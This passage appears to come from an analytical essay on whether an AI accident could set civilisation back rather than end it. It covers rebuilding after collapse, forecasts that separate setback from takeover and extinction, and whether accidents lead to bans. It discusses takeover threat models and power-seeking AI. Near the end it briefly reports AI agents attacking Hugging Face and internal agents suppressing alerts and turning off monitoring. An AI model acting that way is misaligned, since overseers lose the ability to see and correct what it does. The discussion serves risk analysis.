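Britain industrialised with coal that lay near the surface, and much of the world's most accessible fuel and ore is now gone, but Rodriguez argues that plenty remains within reach of simple technology. In 2018, North Antelope Rochelle, an open-pit mine in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal, though they would need a lot of forest. They could melt down scrap metal from abandoned cities before learning to smelt ore.

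Renewable energy is a partial substitute. During the Bosnian War, people built floating generators from car alternators and put them in rivers. In one experiment, a traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The average European uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, counting heating, transport and industry, so a society that relied on such windmills would need almost one per person to live as Europeans do now. It could run electric lights and workshops on far less, but making steel and cement takes enormous amounts of heat.

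Lost skills may be a bigger obstacle to rebuilding than lost fuel. Europeans forgot how to make Roman concrete for well over a thousand years, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Small groups tend to lose skills because most pupils are worse than their teacher and there are too few pupils for one to surpass the teacher. This is how Torres Islanders, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes.

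Books are the main reason to expect better this time. There are about 2.6 million libraries in the world, and Rodriguez counts around 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books can preserve germ theory, crop rotation and the principle of the electric generator, all of which took people thousands of years to discover. They are much worse at teaching surgery or precision machining, but salvaged tools can help make up for skills that nobody has. An accurate metal screw took two or three centuries to develop, but a survivor who finds one in a workshop can use it to cut more.

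Recovery also depends on population growth. At 2.2 per cent a year, the highest global rate on record, survivors would replace a 90 per cent loss in about a century. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that even at the slower pace of early farming societies, recovery would take only about 240 years. But people in most countries now have too few children to replace themselves. At 1.6 children per woman, a population shrinks by almost a quarter each generation and can't recover unless birth rates rise. They might rise if survivors lost access to contraception and needed children to work on farms, but nobody has seen a modern population go through such a change.

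If cities emptied and millions of hungry people tried to hunt and fish, they might wipe out many of the species they relied on. One reader thought the land could then support far fewer hunter-gatherers than it did in the past.

### If civilisation collapses again

Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure there are enough to rebuild many times. Each civilisation uses the easiest fuel and ore first, so the next one has to work harder for the same progress. It would also spend longer in the period when it can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe.

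Suppose a civilisation has a yearly chance r of collapsing during that dangerous period, which lasts N years the first time. If each collapse makes the period f times as long, the chance that the kth civilisation gets through it is

(1 − r)^(N × f^(k−1)).

If the risk of collapse is 0.3 per cent a year, and the period a civilisation must get through starts at 100 years and doubles after each collapse, the first civilisation has a 74 per cent chance of getting through without collapsing, the second 55 per cent and the third 30 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on f, the factor by which the period lengthens after each collapse. With an f of 1.1 instead of 2, the third civilisation has a 70 per cent chance.

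At least after one collapse, f may be small, because the second civilisation would inherit refined metal, existing dams and the knowledge that solar power works, and might be more careful with dangerous technology. But refined metal rusts or ends up scattered in landfill and on the seabed, so it would help people who rebuilt within decades much more than people who needed a thousand years. The depletion argument is therefore strongest for collapses that are slow to reverse or happen repeatedly, and weak for a single blackout.

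### From 1950s technology to advanced chips

Rodriguez's estimates concern industrial society, and a society can be industrial without being able to build AI. A world with the technology of the 1950s would have power grids, cars, antibiotics and a few room-sized computers. People with textbooks and scrap could rebuild much of this. Basic services can also return quickly, as they did in Hiroshima. The atomic bomb destroyed or badly damaged about 90 per cent of the city's buildings, yet by Rodriguez's account some trains were running on the second day, telephones were working a day or so later, and surviving homes had electricity within about a month. But the rest of Japan could send help, and after a worldwide collapse there might be no undamaged region to do so.

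Advanced chips would be harder to recover. Engineers at Bell Labs built the first working transistor in 1947, but manufacturers did not mass-produce chips with extreme-ultraviolet light until about 2019, after some three decades of work on that technique alone. Survivors would avoid many dead ends because they would know which approaches had succeeded. But chip plants keep their detailed recipes as trade secrets, so public libraries don't hold them, and the unwritten skills that Lee described would die with the staff.

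The number of survivors would also limit how soon frontier AI could return. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. If a collapse left 10 million people alive, there would be too few workers even if nobody had to grow food. A population of 800,000 would take just over three centuries to reach 800 million at the fastest growth rate on record, or about seven centuries at the rate of early farmers. Better automation could reduce the number of workers needed, but survivors would have to rebuild the automation too. A severe collapse would therefore probably stop frontier AI for centuries, even if people had electric light again within a few years.

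A milder setback would be much shorter. After a two-year blackout that killed few chip engineers, chip plants would need extensive repairs, but nobody would have to reinvent them. Developers wouldn't have to wait for new chips either, because data centres already contain millions of AI chips, and many would work again once they had power and cooling. Unless the accident destroyed those chips or killed a large share of the specialists, AI development might resume soon after the grid did.

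In a slow recovery, people would regain nuclear weapons long before AI, perhaps by generations. The United States built its first atomic bombs two years before the first transistor, and some existing warheads might survive the collapse.

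## What forecasts say about setback, takeover and extinction

The best-known estimates of the chance of an AI disaster combine setback, takeover and extinction in a single number. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts "p(doom)", the probability of disaster, at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

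A comparison needs two estimates from the same forecasters, one for large AI disasters in general and one for the worst outcome. The share of disasters that stop short of the worst is then

share = 1 − P(worst outcome) / P(large disaster).

### A tenth of humanity or all of it

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how 89 experts on the various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that it would cause extinction, defined as a population below 5,000.

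The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance of extinction, which implies that a catastrophe would have about a 75 per cent chance of stopping short of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent and 0.38 per cent, which implies an 82 per cent chance. These implied chances are roughly the same, even though the experts rated a catastrophe nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did.

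The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at one in 10,000 and of extinction at one in a million, so 99 per cent of such catastrophes would stop short of extinction. If the timing argument is right, this share should be higher in the early years, since AI will probably still need people in 2030. But few people can reliably tell a one in 10,000 chance from one in a million.

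The participants were a biased sample. Of the experts, 42 per cent had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that worries a lot about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The organisers also showed participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5 per cent, and this may have made their answers more alike.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's newest figures, which come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

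| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This time there was no question about extinction, so we can't update the share of catastrophes that stop short of it. The panel also considered much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought there was a 62 per cent chance of one by 2050, while the median superforecaster said 70 per cent and members of the public said 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

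That ranking supports the claim that blunders in vital systems are a leading danger, but it doesn't show that they could set civilisation back. Damage of $100 billion is nearly 20 times what the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest US companies, but only about a thousandth of annual world output. Comparing the experts' 62 per cent with their 5 per cent for a catastrophe under rapid progress suggests that over 90 per cent of the smaller disasters would kill less than a tenth of humanity. A setback caused by AI would almost certainly pass the lower threshold but might not pass the higher one, so these forecasts barely narrow down its probability.

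### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the case for AI takeover into six steps. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

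| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power against their makers' wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
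| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

At the fourth and fifth steps, Carlsmith's estimates were a 13.5 per cent chance of a very costly failure and a 5.4 per cent chance of one that would end in permanent disempowerment. That leaves an 8.1 per cent chance of a very costly failure that people contain, or 60 per cent of the total. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

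Carlsmith's worst outcome is loss of control, whether or not anybody dies, so his figures allow a closer comparison with takeover than the tournament's do. But most of the cases in the 8.1 per cent are not accidents in the narrow sense. The AI systems in his fourth step are already seeking power, so many of these cases would be failed takeovers. And $1 trillion of damage is about 1 per cent of the world's yearly output, so most of them might be expensive scandals that didn't interrupt essential services such as electricity.

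### If an AI catastrophe happened, how deadly would it be?

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have directly estimated how severe an AI catastrophe would be. A series of questions that began in 2018 defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10 per cent in the world's population within five years, and near-extinction as a fall of at least 95 per cent within 25 years. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the person who wrote the questions, gives these forecasts for 2100 as they stood in September 2023. The last column follows from the other two.

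| Cause | Catastrophe | Near-extinction | Share that stops short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 45% |
| Biotechnology | 1.52% | 0.07% | 95% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 98% |

On these numbers, more than half of AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, a far higher share than for any other risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one, but that AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

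Some people think AI risk is even more concentrated at the extreme. In *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, traders bet on whether AI would kill that many people within a three-month period. A commenter (apparently Yudkowsky, judging by a reply) wrote that in most such cases AI would kill everyone. The commenter thought that AI killing half a billion people while leaving Manifold able to pay out was a narrow and unlikely case.

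The reasoning is that a disease tends to run out of people to infect, while an AI with the goal of getting people out of its way would search for survivors, and if it could defeat most of humanity it could probably defeat the rest. This is persuasive for an AI with that goal, but it doesn't apply to accidents, because nothing in them is aimed at killing everyone. A grid failure or an escaped pathogen wouldn't leave fewer survivors because an AI caused it, so the severity of accidents should look more like that of pandemics and wars.

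The Metaculus forecasts have also changed sharply. In September 2024, Metaculus users thought that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, had a 65 per cent chance of cutting the population by 95 per cent or more, compared with 8 per cent for a biological catastrophe. About a month later the AI figure was 68 per cent, with 226 people forecasting on Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. By August 2025, when it appeared beside Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), it was 22 per cent. Another reading of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), from 309 forecasters, gives 30 per cent. The implied chance that an AI catastrophe would cut the population by less than 95 per cent therefore rose from about a third to more than three-quarters in under a year. No event in the world obviously justifies that change, and a few dozen new forecasters may have been enough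 to cause it.

Scoring may also make the forecasts less reliable. One user joked that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be left to collect points if it happens. Others replied that hardly anyone forecasting for 2100 expects to collect points even if humanity survives, but the incentive could matter for nearer dates.

### Surveys of AI researchers

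The largest surveys are of AI researchers, but they are the least useful for separating setback, takeover and extinction. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The question combines extinction with takeover and leaves out every disaster from which people recover, so the answers can't be used to calculate each outcome's share of the risk.

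The answers also depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This narrower event should be less likely, but the median answer was higher, at 10 per cent. The choice of respondents matters too. When the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question, the median was around 50 per cent. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety had a median of 25 per cent. One of them put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

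AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that its researchers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting mainly people worried about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the bias could run the other way, because people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

Newer surveys show more alarm but provide little information about setbacks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in one recent survey want to slow or stop frontier AI. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report that all 24 were rated above a 5 per cent likelihood of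 catastrophic harm. The risks range from fraud and discrimination to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, so "catastrophic" probably covers harms far milder than the death of a tenth of humanity.

### Forecasters who expected slower progress

Most of these estimates come from people who expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

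This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, they more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction when told to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. The 2026 panel's figures for catastrophe by 2050 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But forecasters can misjudge how capable AI will be without misjudging how much harm it will do. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

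The effect of faster progress on the share of disasters that stop short of takeover or extinction is less clear. If robots improve as quickly as software, AI will need people for fewer years and takeover becomes relatively more likely. But the surprises Todd describes are mostly in mathematics, coding and revenue. If software keeps improving faster than robots, there could be a long period in which AI can wreck a power grid but can't run one alone, which is the situation the setback argument depends on.

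### Why the shares don't settle the question

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their median chances of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent respectively. As a check, the organisers asked for the chance that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within five years. The worried group said 32 per cent and the sceptics 1 per cent. These figures can be compared with the earlier ones if AI causes all of those deaths.

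| Forecasters | Large disaster | Worst outcome | Share that stops short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 10% of people die | Extinction | 75% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 10% die | Extinction | 82% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | $1 trillion of damage | Permanent disempowerment | 60% |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 10% die | 95% die | 45% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 10% die | 95% die | 78% |
| Worried group, 2023 | 60% die | Existential catastrophe | 38% |
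| Sceptics, 2023 | 60% die | Existential catastrophe | 88% |

Most of the shares are above half, so most of these forecasters think a large AI disaster would probably leave survivors. RAND's study of extinction supports this view. But such a disaster wouldn't necessarily set civilisation back, because deaths and lost capacity don't always occur together. Nearly all the forecasts measure deaths, and none measures lost technology.

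The forecasts also don't specify the cause of the deaths. Disasters that stop short of extinction include terrorism, wars between states that use AI, and failed takeovers, as well as accidents.

The most serious problem is that people can survive a takeover. The 2023 collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a million-year collapse with a tiny economy or fewer than a million people. One reader objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers they expected, because the economy would probably boom under AI control and whoever was in charge would keep some people alive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that about 25 per cent of takeovers would lead to extinction.

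A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 3 per cent of AI catastrophes other than takeovers end in extinction, much as forecasters expect for wars and pandemics, and that a share e of deadly takeovers do. If x is the share of all AI catastrophes that end in extinction, the share u that are not takeovers is

u = (e − x) / (e − 0.03).

The AI experts' figures from 2022 make x 25 per cent. If every deadly takeover ends in extinction, 77 per cent of AI catastrophes are not takeovers. If half do, the figure is 53 per cent, and if only a quarter do, it is zero. The two forecasts are therefore consistent with takeovers making up anywhere from 23 per cent to 100 per cent of AI catastrophes.

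### A better question

Forecasters could estimate the chance of a setback if someone asked them directly about lost capacity. The question could be, "Before 2040, will the world's output of advanced AI chips and the computing power of its working AI data centres both fall at least 90 per cent below their peaks for three years, mainly because of damage, deaths or lost supplies?" The last clause excludes falls caused mainly by a collapse in demand or by a ban, which needs a separate question.

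Forecasters would then divide their probability among an AI accident, deliberate misuse, a war that no AI error started, a failed takeover, and anything unrelated to AI. They would also estimate the chance of a lasting takeover, with or without survivors, and of extinction. The ratio should be calculated separately for each person, because dividing one group median by another can mix the views of people who disagree strongly. It would help to repeat the questions for several dates and under two assumptions, that AI becomes self-sufficient by 2035 and that it does not.

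Takeover would be the hardest outcome to define. One leader who took part in the February 2026 survey wondered how much control most people have over how they spend their time even now.

It is also difficult to reward accuracy when the forecasters may be dead or the internet gone before the answer is known. The 2022 tournament partly got around this by rewarding people for predicting what other careful forecasters would say, though that can reward conformity. Researchers can also look for early signs that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about such signs for extinction. For setbacks, a useful question might be whether an AI fault will cut off electricity to ten million people for a week before 2030.

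AI systems could soon answer hundreds of such questions cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody has established how well they do on conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chance of another. Researchers could start by testing them on small failures that happen every month, for example by asking how often a faulty software update at one company disrupts its customers' suppliers.

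## Whether an accident would make people stop AI, and whether to welcome that

An AI accident could stop AI development without damaging any chip plants if it frightened governments into banning the most advanced models. Some philosophers see such a ban as one of humanity's better chances of surviving AI. If they are right, preventing small accidents might make an AI takeover more likely by making a ban less likely.

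### How an accident could lead to a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years of AI: extremely powerful AI might be too hard to build, people might ban it, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that meant to. Humanity perishes only if all four fail, so the risk of destruction is found by multiplying their chances of failure. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of working, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should put that risk at 6.25 per cent. Raising the chance of a ban to 75 per cent would halve it.

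A ban faces three obstacles. Many people don't believe that AI threatens humanity's survival. Governments and companies have a lot to gain from AI. And a country that stops alone gives up the rewards while its rivals go on creating the risk. The philosophers quote a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei said that during the world wars, industries had put their countries' needs before profit because they understood there was an emergency. With AI, he said, there was only "a line on a graph" that a few people believed in.

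An accident could provide the emergency. It could also help rivals coordinate by creating a Schelling point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station without having agreed to. Similarly, an accident might make it obvious to every government which capability to ban.

But a ban prompted by an accident might be too narrow. After a blackout caused by AI grid controllers, the natural response would be to take AI out of control rooms, which would leave companies free to train more powerful models. An accident would also do little to weaken the incentives to build AI, which would be as profitable and as useful to armies as before.

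Vredenburgh gives a reason to think that an accident is still more likely than calm debate to stop AI. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Applied to all future AI development at once, the principle might require a ban. Applied to one new model, it probably wouldn't, because each model adds a lot of value and only a little risk. Politicians can choose which way to apply it, and their record on climate change suggests they will judge one model at a time. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the total risk must cross the threshold at some point, and that each year of development makes the next harder to stop, which ought to count against allowing development now. They concede that this is a claim about how governments should apply the principle and doesn't predict what they will do.

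An accident is most likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and the system responsible has no easy fix. The last two conditions are hard to meet because people tend to blame human error or assume that engineers can remove whatever went wrong. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Deaths in the accident | Chance it happens | Chance it then leads to a ban | Chance of both |
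|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Hundreds of thousands | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Hundreds of millions | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |

On these numbers, a ban would most likely follow a medium-sized accident, even though most accidents are small and the largest ones are the most convincing. A near miss might also lead to a ban, as might an accident faked by people who want one.

AI development could also stall without a formal ban. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that a visible accident or near miss could change liability law and public opinion so much that further large steps would no longer make commercial sense, even if they were still technically possible.

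### What past disasters did

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer several precedents for an accident stopping a technology, including the Hindenburg disaster, which they say ended the development of airships. The Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, and 36 people died. But the crash of a US Navy airship, the Akron, had killed 73 people four years earlier without ending airship development. The Hindenburg burned in front of film cameras, and aeroplanes were about to start carrying passengers across the Atlantic much faster. People therefore lost little by giving up airships, whereas nothing comparable is about to replace AI.

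The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 injured nobody. Yet the philosophers note, citing a 2019 article, that nobody had built a nuclear power plant from scratch in the United States since the accident. The accident explains only part of this. American utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. After the accident, they finished dozens of reactors already under construction, and two new ones started up at an existing plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

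The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was far worse, and countries reacted to it in very different ways. Italians voted against nuclear power the following year, and Italy closed its plants. France went on building reactors. The Soviet Union and then Ukraine kept other reactors at Chernobyl running until 2000. A national ban like Italy's protects people from accidents at home, but a ban on frontier AI in one country would protect them much less, because a dangerous model built in another country could still harm them.

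Some much deadlier technologies have never faced a ban. The philosophers put deaths at about seven million a year from air pollution and more than a million from cars. Governments have responded with catalytic converters, seat belts and speed limits. The deaths come a few at a time, and nearly everyone depends on the technology that causes them. If people come to rely on AI as they rely on cars, they may tolerate a steady toll of AI accidents too.

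The philosophers count Covid-19 as an encouraging example, because it led to calls for a global agreement on pandemics. The World Health Organization's members adopted one in May 2025, but it doesn't ban research that could make viruses more dangerous. Some scientists suspect that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident and others that it began with infected animals at a market, and neither side has proved its case. That uncertainty weakened the argument for a ban, even though the pandemic had killed millions of people. An AI accident could be just as hard to explain if logs were missing or several companies' systems were involved.

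These cases suggest that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how people will respond. Their response seems to depend more on whether the disaster is sudden and easy to picture, and on whether they can manage without the technology.

Earlier AI scandals produced narrow rules that each dealt with one use of AI and did not restrict the underlying technology. Examples in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) include the campaign against a discriminatory algorithm for sorting British visa applications, a law on the use of AI in job interviews, and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves.

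### How long a ban would last

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want a ban that protects humanity for thousands of years, but they admit that none of their precedents has influenced technology for even a thousand years. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. For an even chance of lasting a millennium, a ban would need a yearly chance of collapse below 0.07 per cent.

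A temporary ban could still be valuable. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) point out in *Automation and its Discontents* that it would give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, though they worry that a hostile public might ban that research too.

A successful ban would also prevent the incidents that remind people why they wanted it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers whether governments should relax limits on development if AI stops causing incidents. It concludes that a period without incidents would be weak evidence for doing so, because it would show only that the permitted systems were safe, and the forbidden ones might not be. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage incidents, and establishing who caused them would be a problem here too. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to people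 who meant to do harm, so most of the incidents it recorded that year were not accidents.

An accident might also come too late for governments to act on it. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists trends that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if everyone agreed that they should. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, researchers are publishing ways to train models across scattered computers, and companies are racing to automate AI research. A ban in 2026 would have to cover a few large companies and their suppliers, but a ban after an accident in 2036 might have to cover thousands of small groups.

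### The reaction to the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of these ideas. Within three days of OpenAI's announcement that its agents were responsible, members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, reports that the bill would require the top AI companies to build a way to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

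In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Technology executives were urging the United Nations to act at the same time (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). But lawmakers could not agree on what to do, and President Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

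The bills were still in committee in December, although by then there was little doubt that the public wanted AI regulated. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Wanting guardrails is very different from wanting a ban, however. Executives and whistleblowers had also been warning about AI that improves itself, so the attack caused only part of the alarm.

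California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, considers the company a public nuisance because its practices could endanger critical infrastructure, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 for each proven violation of a consumer protection law. These remedies could make OpenAI more careful, but they would not stop it or its competitors from building more powerful models.

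OpenAI did not stop. In September it published its AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem mentioned in the previous section. In early October, according to Boone, it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

The attack met only one of the three conditions for a ban. OpenAI confirmed that its AI was responsible. But the damage was small. Xinhua reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt. There also seemed to be a fix, since OpenAI promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Bonta's case also makes the problem look fixable. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, which implies that a more careful company would have prevented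 it.

Cappelen and his colleagues advise people who want a ban to blame the whole industry for an accident rather than a few bad actors. OpenAI's defence against California's lawsuit fits this advice better than the lawsuit does. A spokesman complained that the state had singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If so, punishing OpenAI will not solve it.

The lack of a ban after such a minor incident is weak evidence of how governments would respond to thousands of deaths. It does show that a near miss may not be enough to prompt a ban, even if it is widely publicised and its cause is undisputed.

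### The case against preventing accidents

If accidents lead to bans, preventing a smaller accident can make a larger one more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. Without the measure, the city would have been lost, but its destruction might have led to a ban that saved everyone else.

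They propose "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident, when one occurs, to secure a ban. They don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, since preventing one saves its victims and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

Another paper goes further, arguing that safety work can make things worse even if accidents never lead to a ban. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't save her from falling, but it will help her to climb higher first, so she may die when she would otherwise have broken a few bones. It would be kinder to refuse. The argument about AI has the same structure:

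1. AI will eventually fail badly, killing at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the more harm people should expect.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They don't claim it applies to all safety work. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help anyone build a more dangerous scalpel.

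A simple model shows how the argument works. Suppose the chance of failure each year is p, the harm from a failure in the first year would be H, and the harm grows by a factor g each year. The expected harm from the first failure is then

H × p / (1 − g(1 − p)),

provided that g(1 − p) is below 1. If potential harm grows by 20 per cent a year and the yearly chance of failure is 50 per cent, the expected harm is 1.25H. Halving the chance of failure to 25 per cent doubles the expected harm to 2.5H, because the first failure tends to come later, when AI is stronger. At a yearly chance below about 17 per cent, the expected harm grows without limit, although in reality it can't exceed the loss of everything.

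### Is failure inevitable?

In the model, the chance of failure never changes. If it instead started at 10 per cent and safety research halved it every year, the chance that AI ever fails would be only about 19 per cent, and the expected harm would be less than a quarter of H. So the argument depends heavily on whether safety can improve faster than danger grows.

The philosophers call people who believe this optimists, and give three reasons to doubt them. First, safety measures rely on fallible people, such as regulators, programmers and whoever has to press the off switch, and there is a limit to how reliable people can become. Second, near-perfect safety requires precision, while random use of great power is enough to do damage. Third, using AI to improve safety might keep safety and danger in balance on average as both increase, but safety has to stay ahead the whole time, because a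 brief lapse could be disastrous.

These are good reasons to expect some failures over thousands of years, since even a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to 63 per cent over a millennium. They are weaker reasons to think failure inevitable in the next few decades. Airliners have become much larger since the 1960s, yet fatal crashes per flight have become far rarer, even though pilots and mechanics are as fallible as anyone. But airlines learned from many crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. Aircraft also have a maximum size, and AI may not have a comparable limit.

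### Does harm grow with power?

More capable AI can usually do more damage, but the damage also depends on what people connect it to. A weaker AI that controls a national power grid could do more harm than a far more capable one that only proves theorems. The philosophers compare this to pillows and spikes at the bottom of the cliff, which can make a low fall worse than a high one. Their argument requires only that accidents with more capable AI are worse on average.

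Mitigation tries to limit the harm from a failure, as pillows soften a climber's fall. A relay that disconnects a transformer before it burns out does this for a failure of any size, and doesn't make AI more powerful. The philosophers don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, and they accept that some could both prevent failures and limit their harm. But they doubt whether mitigation could contain an extremely powerful AI, because undoing damage is harder than causing it and some losses are permanent. They also warn that mitigation can change when failures happen, as chalk can change when a climber falls. Good relays would partly have this effect if they persuaded a utility to hand its whole network to an AI.

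That doubt is less troubling for accidents than for takeovers, because in an accident no enemy is trying to defeat the relays.

### Does safety work help AI to grow?

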